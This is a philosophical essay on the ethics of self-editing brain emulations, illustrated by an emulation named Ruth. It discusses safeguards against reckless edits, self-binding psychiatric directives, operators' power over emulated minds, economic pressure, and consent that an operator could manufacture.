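A month's delay before an edit takes effect would prevent most reckless edits. If Ruth asked at midnight to feel less guilt and had to confirm the request a month later, she would usually have changed her mind. The software would have to count only the time she experienced. Otherwise she could have herself paused for a month and wake up just as reckless, with the edit ready. The software would also have to apply the same delay to any request to shorten it.

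Delay doesn't prevent Gandhi's kind of error, because at 95% he is calm and will still want the same thing next month. It is also cruel to someone who needs relief right away.

An edit could instead take effect at once and expire after a week unless Ruth renewed it. This helps with inertia, since she would return to her old settings by doing nothing. But the timing of the decision matters a great deal, because if the software asks her on the last evening of the week, she will still be feeling less guilty and will probably say yes. It would be better to restore the old setting, leave her with it for a few days and then ask. She would then have to face several nights of the original guilt, plus any guilt over what she did during the week.

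She could also lock the guilt setting so that nobody could lower it. But she could still avoid guilt by filtering out Tom's mother's messages or deleting the memory of her promise, because she would then know of nothing to feel guilty about. A lock that blocked every such route would have to cover most of her mind. It would also preserve her mistakes, and whoever could undo it would have a good deal of power over her.

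### Backups and trusted friends

The edited Ruth might never restore a backup made before her first edit, but it would still be useful for comparison. Gandhi's fence moved because each new version of him measured from himself. Software could check Ruth's settings against the original backup before each edit and refuse any edit, however small, that would take her more than 5% away from it.

That requires a measure of distance, and counting the changed settings isn't enough, because some affect Ruth far more than others. Learning also changes her settings without any editing. Ten years of ordinary life alone might take her past the limit, and the software would then refuse every edit she tried, including one to undo a mistake.

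Ruth could ask a friend to approve each edit. A friend can notice things a measurement can't, such as that Ruth has stopped asking after people. The best person to ask would be someone who was not under the same pressure as Ruth. Tom's brother knows her well, but he wants her to keep looking after his mother, so he might veto an edit that was good for Ruth but bad for his family. A friend who was also an emulation might be editing himself, and if he and Ruth drifted in the same direction, they would seem normal to each other.

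In Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), people who live as software can run an "outlook", a program that keeps steering its user's mind back towards a chosen set of values. In the numerical illustration, an outlook would supply a restoring pull that didn't fade when Ruth's concern did. It is probably the most effective remedy here against a slow series of edits. But it would also pull Ruth back when her values changed because she had learned something. If she came to see, after years of knowing Tom's mother, that the daily calls were making her more dependent, the outlook might correct this as drift. Ruth would have much the same trouble as the realistic agent that wants to stop learning, and if she had chosen the outlook badly, she might be unable to want to remove it.

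### Trying the edit on a copy

Unlike any living person, an emulation like Ruth could copy herself, make the edit in the copy, and run the copy for a while to see what happens. She could also test directly for a runaway series of edits by giving the copy full control over her own guilt for a year and counting how often the copy lowered it.

One copy who came through well wouldn't prove much. Suppose Ruth ran ten copies, gave each a different year, and none got into trouble. If their results were independent, the true risk could still be as high as 26%, since at that risk all ten would avoid trouble about one time in twenty. To bring that upper limit below 5%, she would need 59 copies, all of whom avoided trouble. As with Paul's vampires, the copies' own opinions of the change would be less useful evidence than their behaviour.

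If Ruth is conscious, so is each copy. If an edit goes wrong, the copy who received it may be frightened or miserable for a year so that Ruth can avoid the same fate. Once Ruth has her result, she no longer needs the woman she tested the edit on.

Stopping a copy after an hour might be like losing the memory of an evening. Hanson has suggested that emulations would come to see the end of a short-lived copy in roughly that way. Parfit's view of survival gives this some support, because nearly everything that mattered in the copy continues in Ruth. The comparison is much less convincing after a year, when the copy has made friends Ruth has never met. If the copy has also changed as much as the test was meant to detect, Ruth is no longer a good continuation of her.

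Ruth could agree beforehand that the copy would be stopped, and the copy would remember agreeing. But research volunteers who agree beforehand can still withdraw, and a copy who has come to want her life should have at least that right. She is owed a way to end the test early and, if she wants it, somewhere to go on living afterwards. Pausing and storing her is better than deleting her, but only if somebody intends to start her again. It would also be wrong for Ruth to edit the copy so that the copy didn't mind being deleted. These obligations make a careful test expensive, and anyone who ran 59 copies for a year would owe them to every copy.

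### People who ask to be overruled

Some people with mental illnesses already make arrangements like Ulysses's. In a self-binding directive, they consent in advance to hospital admission and treatment during a future crisis, even if they refuse them at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), they can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it was written for.

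*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people who completed it and reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was probably or definitely a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

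The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. In this group, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% opposed. Of the supporters, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Many described a definite switch from one state to another, and some said they became a different person. One supporter said that giving staff permission to detain her "gives back the power to me".

Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for instance that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Forty per cent said that their thinking when ill was still valid, and the same proportion objected that overruling them would violate their rights or dignity. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state and did far more harm when depressed.

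Doctors had detained 36% of the supporters at some time, compared with 25% of the opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

The response rate was under 6%, so people with an interest in planning their care may be heavily overrepresented. Of those who gave reasons, 87% were white British. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since it began with the statement that some people thought the idea was a good one. It also used the phrase having a care plan "respected", which is milder than most people would use for being taken to hospital against their will.

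Self-binding directives are harder to put into practice than to approve of. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Netherlands has had a law on them since 2008. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), who compared research from three countries under the same main title, explain that a Dutch directive must describe the circumstances that trigger it, the treatment and the longest time it may last. An independent doctor must confirm that the writer has mental capacity, the ability to decide about treatment in the light of her own values. But getting legal authorisation to act on the directive can take more than four weeks, by which time the crisis may already have caused harm. Scholten and colleagues also found worries about relatives putting pressure on the writer, instructions that nobody can find in a crisis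 and outdated documents. German law doesn't allow people to order their own compulsory treatment.

In England and Wales, a new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). NHS Providers says the Act will require clinicians to take account of a patient's "advance choice document" and to give a reason if they depart from it. Such a document is a much weaker restraint than the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast, since the clinician can still decide otherwise.

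The most useful finding for Ruth's case is that people often justified the directives by a clear break between being well and being ill. Patients know both states, recover from the illness, and can revoke the directive once they are well. An edited Ruth might be calm and clear-headed, with no illness to recover from. The usual justification for overruling someone would then be missing, even though she might be further from her original self than most patients ever get.

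### Whether the earlier self has the right to decide

The philosopher Dan Brock called this kind of self-binding a "tyranny of the present". *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) explains his objection that autonomy includes being able to revise one's idea of a good life and act on the revision. On his view, the earlier self has no right to stop the later self if nothing is wrong with her decision-making. The paper defends people who would take a drug to end a love that goes against their own better judgement, and it finds no decisive objection to binding oneself in this way.

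Philosophers who write about medical cases tend to say that whether a later self can revoke an earlier decision depends on what the later self can still understand. *New VSED Advance Directive* (2025) concerns people who have asked in advance that carers stop giving them food and drink by mouth if they reach advanced dementia. The paper argues that someone in that state who reaches for a glass of water hasn't revoked her directive, because she can't understand what it is or that she would be revoking it.

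*Consent in flux* (2026) takes the opposite side in a different case, in which a volunteer agrees to have a brain implant removed when a study ends but later wants to keep it. The implant may have changed her, but a change of preference doesn't show that she has become less able to decide. If she is competent, her present wish should normally count for more than the form she signed.

The Parkinson's patient whose stimulator made him manic falls between these cases, because his doctors had him decide while it was off. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests he may have chosen to have it on because he felt more like himself that way. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculative, since it rests on her interpretation of the case rather than anything he said.

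If Ruth's edits left her unable to follow an argument or remember her promises, her earlier self would have a good claim to overrule her. But suppose they left her just as intelligent and only less concerned about Tom's mother, so that she understands the promise but thinks it was sentimental. A test of competence would probably find nothing wrong with her, and anyone who counts that concern as part of competence is already siding with the earlier Ruth. Pettigrew's weighted average could give both of them a share in the decision, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

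Brock's objection applies to edits as well as locks. If Ruth locks her guilt setting, her later self can at least resent the lock and argue for its removal, but if she lowers the setting for good, her later self may never want to raise it again. A permanent edit therefore controls her later self more thoroughly than a lock does. Someone who thinks Ruth has no right to bind her later self should be at least as worried about letting her edit that self without restriction.

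How much authority the earlier Ruth needs also depends on what she arranges. She might have the software refuse to reduce her guilt any further for a year, or have it raise her guilt to its old level if she stops ringing. The refusal removes an option but leaves the later Ruth's mind as it is. Raising her guilt requires a much better claim to authority, because she goes from content one evening to full of remorse the next morning through a decision by a woman she no longer agrees with. The earlier Ruth could reasonably set up the refusal on her own, and leave it to Tom's mother or a friend to talk the later Ruth into restoring the remorse.

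## When someone else holds the controls

Someone else has to hold the key to a lock that Ruth can't open, and that person may be able to change her as well as refuse her requests. The commands that let Ruth lower her own guilt would also let an operator lower it. If he had access and she didn't, he could use all six degrees of control on her, from choosing what she looks at to deleting her love for Tom. People can already change a living brain with drugs or electrodes, but they have to reach the body first, and the patient usually notices. An operator could change Ruth by editing a file while she was paused.

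### What an operator could do

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) warned that anyone with access could erase or change an emulation's mental states. He added that an emulation has no self-contained body, so its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and that someone could illegally copy it without its knowledge. He proposed that emulations have strict privacy and either legal protection for the hardware they run on or ownership of it, since it is in a sense their body.

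He also thought that encryption or tamper-resistant chips might help. Computers can already calculate with encrypted data without decoding it, though very slowly. If the method ever became fast enough for a brain emulation, an operator could run Ruth without being able to read her thoughts or tell which numbers to change. But the operator could still switch her off, slow her down or start a second copy of her.

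In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also discussed how to give emulations a good life. He suggested giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice, and said simulated worlds might be too boring and need enriching. He warned that a human emulation could have legal rights and still have a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. He also asked whether an emulation should have the right to run at normal speed so it could take part in the society outside.

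A virtual painkiller is also an edit that somebody else makes. The experimenter has to decide for a mouse because nobody can ask it. Ruth can answer for herself, so an operator who saw her crying and quietly raised her mood would be taking that decision away from her, even if she felt better.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) write that someone running a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would have "godlike powers". This person could adjust the inhabitants' psychology, cause disasters, raise the dead, or undo events by going back to a saved point. They conclude that the person would also have a god's obligations, including a duty to prevent needless suffering. Anyone who could set a being's usual level of happiness would be directly responsible for much of its joy and misery.

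Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that making someone gives a person more responsibility for her than he would have for a stranger. On their view, the operator couldn't defend his treatment of Ruth by saying that she owes him her existence and should be grateful for whatever she gets. They compare this defence to that of parents who kill their son painlessly on his ninth birthday because they would rather spend the money on a boat. The boy wouldn't have existed without them and had eight happy years, but neither fact gives them the right to end his life.

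### Degrees of vulnerability

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether this dependence makes it wrong to create emulations at all. He starts from a definition of vulnerability by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. Applied to Ruth, it makes her vulnerable to the operator if three conditions hold:

1. She lacks something that she needs in order to flourish, or that is part of flourishing.
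2. She can get it only from him.
3. He can withhold it at his discretion.

Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats each condition as a matter of degree. Ruth is less vulnerable if what she lacks is useful but not essential, if more people can supply it, or if rules limit when the operator may refuse. Suppose she needs somewhere to run, and each company has a 20% chance of turning her away. If there is only one company, she has a 20% chance of finding nowhere to run. With three companies that decide independently, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if all three rent their computers from the same data centre and its owner makes the decision, the chance is 20% again.

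People often make themselves vulnerable without anything being wrong, for example when they marry or board a plane. Chomanski argues that they choose to do so, and that their dependence is usually smaller or shorter than an emulation's. An emulation can't agree to anything before it exists. He compares the emulation to a small child with an adult's mind who may never stop needing others to keep her alive. The comparison fits Ruth less well if she agreed to her own scan and is still the same person.

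To work out when imposing such dependence is wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but she will carry a hidden device through which Balthasar alone can change her personality, intelligence and moods, or kill her. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always does what justice requires, but wrong in a world where people enjoy hurting one another. Laws wouldn't help in the second world because equally cruel people would enforce them. The real world is somewhere in between, so the answer depends on how far we can expect people not to abuse their power.

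The obvious precautions are to license operators, inspect them and punish abuse, but Chomanski objects that the inspectors would be as selfish and ignorant as the operators. He cites several studies of child protection that found mandatory reporting and official investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and notes that little solid evidence shows research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Sandberg's legal safeguards would depend on the same kind of officials.

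Chomanski prefers competition. Emulations could earn money, pay rival agencies to protect them, and switch agencies if they were unhappy. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. An agency that looked after Ruth badly would lose her fees, so even a selfish agency would have a reason to treat her well.

### An operator who can remove the wish to leave

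Suppose Ruth's agency has enough access to her system to guard it, and she starts to think about leaving. The agency could improve its service, or it could edit her to make her less dissatisfied. If the edit is cheaper and nobody finds out, competition rewards the agency for making it. After the edit, Ruth turns down a rival's better terms because she sincerely likes where she is, so she looks just like a loyal customer. Having several agencies to choose from makes her less vulnerable only while she can still want to switch.

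Leaving is also less final for software than for a person. Ruth moves to another company by having her data copied there, and the old company might secretly keep the original. One Ruth would then wake up at the new company, while another would still be at the old one, believing the transfer had failed.

Chomanski could answer that a rival would have a reason to look for such an edit, because exposing it could win over all the agency's other customers. In a footnote, he suggests that if an emulation is the same person as the original, she could sign a protection contract before the scan. Ruth could have used that contract to require a yearly audit, in which an independent examiner compared her current attitude to the agency with her original one. This would be a form of self-binding, made before any operator could edit her wishes.

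His proposal for animal emulations may suit an edited Ruth even better. An emulated cat can't shop around for protection, so he would let outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages. If someone had removed Ruth's wish to leave, she couldn't shop around effectively either. The court would still have to find that the agency had harmed her while she testified that she was happy. Another drawback, which Chomanski admits, is that people who make money from such lawsuits would profit from abuse.

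### A kind operator

In the genie's first world, Balthasar never misuses the device, and Chomanski finds nothing wrong with his having it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the child is still not free. He defends republicanism, a theory of freedom named after the Roman republic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as valuing independence from arbitrary power, or "non-domination". Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that for the Romans a free person could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever other people wanted. A slave had no such protection, however much a kind master let him do.

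IEET's *Freedom* discusses an example Pettit takes from Mary Wollstonecraft. In her time, a wife could do little without her husband's permission, but she might charm a mild husband so completely that he never interfered with her. If freedom were only the absence of interference, her charm would have made her free, which Pettit thinks can't be right. He is extending Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner doesn't become free by losing his desire to go outside. Ruth could edit herself to please the operator or to want only what he permits, and so do either more thoroughly than any wife or prisoner. The operator would then never need to refuse her anything, but he would have as much power over her as before.

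Suppose Ruth holds the permissions for her own mind, while her neighbour Miriam has to send each request to an operator. He has approved all forty of Miriam's requests, each within a minute, and over the year the two women have made the same edits to their minds. But his record doesn't include requests Miriam was afraid to make. She words her requests to suit him and doesn't complain about the noise from his other customers. He could also start refusing her requests tomorrow, or sell the company to someone less generous.

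These effects give Miriam good reason to want her own permissions. On Pettit's stronger claim, she would be less free than Ruth even if she behaved exactly as Ruth does and the operator was certain never to refuse. This is harder to accept, because somebody can always reach the machine that Ruth runs on, so on a strict reading Ruth could never be free either. Pettit can reply that domination comes in degrees, and that Ruth is much freer if anyone who interferes with her has to answer to a court. But then her freedom depends on officials, which is what first raised Chomanski's doubts.

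If Ruth held all her own permissions, nobody could stop her on a reckless night. A republican can allow her to give some of them away. Pettit gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return it sooner, he is following the drinker's instructions, and the drinker can still change the arrangement by waiting a day. Ruth could give a friend a veto over her edits on similar terms. Miriam's operator, by contrast, decides according to his own wishes, and she cannot take the power back.

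### Pressure without an operator

Even with no operator to fear, Ruth might not be able to afford to stay as she is. Hanson imagines an economy in which companies can copy a good worker as often as they like, and do so until wages fall to within about four times the cost of renting a computer to run on. Most emulations work perhaps twelve hours a day, and many exist only for a short task. At those wages, Ruth would have little left to pay one of Chomanski's protection agencies.

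Suppose that editing someone to enjoy her work makes her 10% more productive than Ruth. Companies keep copying the contented worker until her wage only just covers her rent, say 100 a day. Ruth then earns 100/1.1, or about 91, and can't pay her own rent of 100. Running more slowly wouldn't help her, because in Hanson's scenario rent and output are both roughly proportional to speed. At half speed, she would pay 50 and earn about 45. She could move somewhere cheaper if such a place existed, live on savings, or accept the edit.

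In Hanson's scenario, one way out is to retire, which emulations can do cheaply by running very slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, Ruth's rent would be 0.1 a day, which modest savings might cover for a long time. But she would experience less than four days for every ten years outside, and Tom's mother would probably die before Ruth's first week was over.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a harsher version of this pressure. A company could save an emulation at her most alert, copy her for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times over for work that takes less than an hour. The company could also try different training methods or changes to the brain software on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Most people would want to escape deletion, but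 groups of copies willing to die for shared aims would work more cheaply, so they could become most of the population in an unregulated market.

Shulman's argument concerns willingness to sacrifice oneself, so it doesn't show that contented workers would outcompete miserable ones, who might work just as hard if the alternative was deletion. He also expects competition to force people to adopt profitable changes that risk insanity or altered values. A company that refused to make such changes might lose its business to one that made them, and a country that banned them could fall behind other countries in the same way. Bostrom (2004) had already explored scenarios in *The Future of Human Evolution* in which unguided competition gradually eliminates what people care about while producing ever more complex forms of life.

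Hanson defends the lives in his scenario by comparing them with those of nearly all animals and most people before the industrial era, who also lived close to subsistence but were much worse off. His emulations need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He says life seems good to most of them. He adds that every era has rejected some values of the one before, so we may dislike their world only because we don't live in it.

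Their satisfaction is weaker evidence if companies copy only the people who love the life. Suppose that companies scan 1,000 people, of whom 900 hate the life and 100 love it. The companies make a million copies of each person who loves it and none of the others. A survey would then find almost everyone satisfied, although nine-tenths of the people who had tried the life hated it. The hundred million copies would still really be satisfied, so the sampling problem is no reason to pity them.

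A separate objection is that their satisfaction comes from having so few alternatives. If someone has stopped wanting what she can't have, her contentment doesn't show that she is well off. Elster, who wrote about Ulysses, examined such "adaptive preferences" in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to take pleasure in very little.

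In Hanson's account, this objection applies to fewer emulations than one might expect. He assumes that engineers can make only limited tweaks, so companies get hard-working emulations mainly by choosing hard-working people to scan. A surgeon who loved twelve-hour days before her scan hasn't adapted her desires to her new circumstances. The objection applies better to Ruth if she has herself edited to love filing because she is about to lose her home. Her edit is deliberate, and Elster thought deliberate attempts to shape one's own character were more compatible with autonomy than the fox's unconscious change. But she would not have chosen the edit if she could have paid the rent. Offering her a better job afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would turn it down to go on filing.

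In 1999, a member of a mailing list looked forward to using technology to replace people's wants with the ones they wanted to have. The novelist Charles Stross, playing devil's advocate, replied that some regimes would use it to make people want what the regime wanted. Such a regime could claim to be abolishing unhappiness, and adjust the feelings of anyone who disliked it.

In his reply, *Re: Uploads and betrayal* (1999), Hanson accepted that a regime could do this but asked how well its subjects would compete. Unhappiness often prompts people to try something different, so crudely making them happy could leave them worse at solving problems. This offers some protection against a clumsy regime with rivals. A regime without rivals could tolerate the loss, and a more careful one could let people stay unhappy about a faulty machine while making them content with the government. Hanson conceded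 that groups of "happily subservient creatures" might compete perfectly well.

### Consent that the operator could have produced

We would normally believe Ruth if she said she was happy to work for her operator, but the same statement would mean much less from Emma, an emulation described in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025). The company OpenMind builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and wants her to be safe and useful. Its staff put her in false situations to test her, and when they dislike her choice, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They make her hold the approved values deeply, in a way that feels authentic to her, and give her an aversion to reflecting on them.

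Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind couldn't justify all this by saying that Emma agrees to it. She couldn't have agreed to the process that produced her agreement, because the process came first. Her consent also isn't informed, since the process depends on deceiving her. They also ask for stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits somebody else, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. And since Emma's mind keeps changing, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

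Some philosophers think creating a willing servant can be acceptable. Steve Petersen imagines a machine that makes people whose greatest desire is to serve, and argues that using it would wrong nobody. But OpenMind changed values Emma already had, and an operator would have to do the same to Ruth. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, also object to giving a new mind the desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers. They want such minds to be free to explore values other than those their makers chose.

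Suppose Ruth's unedited judgement is equally likely to be for or against staying with her operator, and that she answers honestly. If he would never edit her, a yes shows that her own judgement favours staying. If there is a 50% chance that he would change her mind before letting her say no, a yes raises the probability that her own judgement favoured staying to only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%. If he would always change her mind, the probability stays at 50%, so her yes is no evidence of her own judgement. This is true even if he never needed to edit her, because she would have said yes whichever way she judged.

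The operator could also get Ruth's agreement without editing her values. He could ask her to stay and, if she refused, restore her from a copy saved just before the conversation and try different words. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, he would have a 64% chance of getting a yes within twenty attempts. Ruth would remember only one friendly conversation, in which she freely agreed. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that emulations can have "partial deaths", losing only what has happened since the last backup. The operator would cause a partial death each time he restored Ruth after a refusal.

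Consent would be better evidence if he couldn't tamper with it. Ruth could write down her wishes before the scan, though she couldn't foresee everything he might ask for. A third party could record every edit and restoration in a log he couldn't alter. An independent body could also store an early copy of her out of his reach, and wake that copy to ask about a major change. The copy would answer from Ruth's original values, which might differ from the ones she would have now if nobody had interfered. Waking the copy would also create the same obligations as testing an edit on a copy.

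Existing law offers little help. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to mental integrity, and Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which supports mental privacy and freedom of thought and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, and all these texts were written for people with living nervous systems. A court might decide that Ruth was not a person, or that her stored settings were not brain activity. Even if it decided both points in her favour, it would have to decide whether these protections stopped an operator from copying her, slowing her down or restoring her from an earlier backup.

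George Dvorsky, who reported Sandberg's talk for Gizmodo, has proposed rights for emulations, including full access to their own source code, privacy for their mental states, and protection from anyone manipulating their code against their will. An operator could get around the last of these by first changing what Ruth wanted and then making the edits she now agreed to. The first change would violate her right, but she might no longer want to complain about it. Someone else would need the right to complain for her, and access to a record of what she had wanted before.
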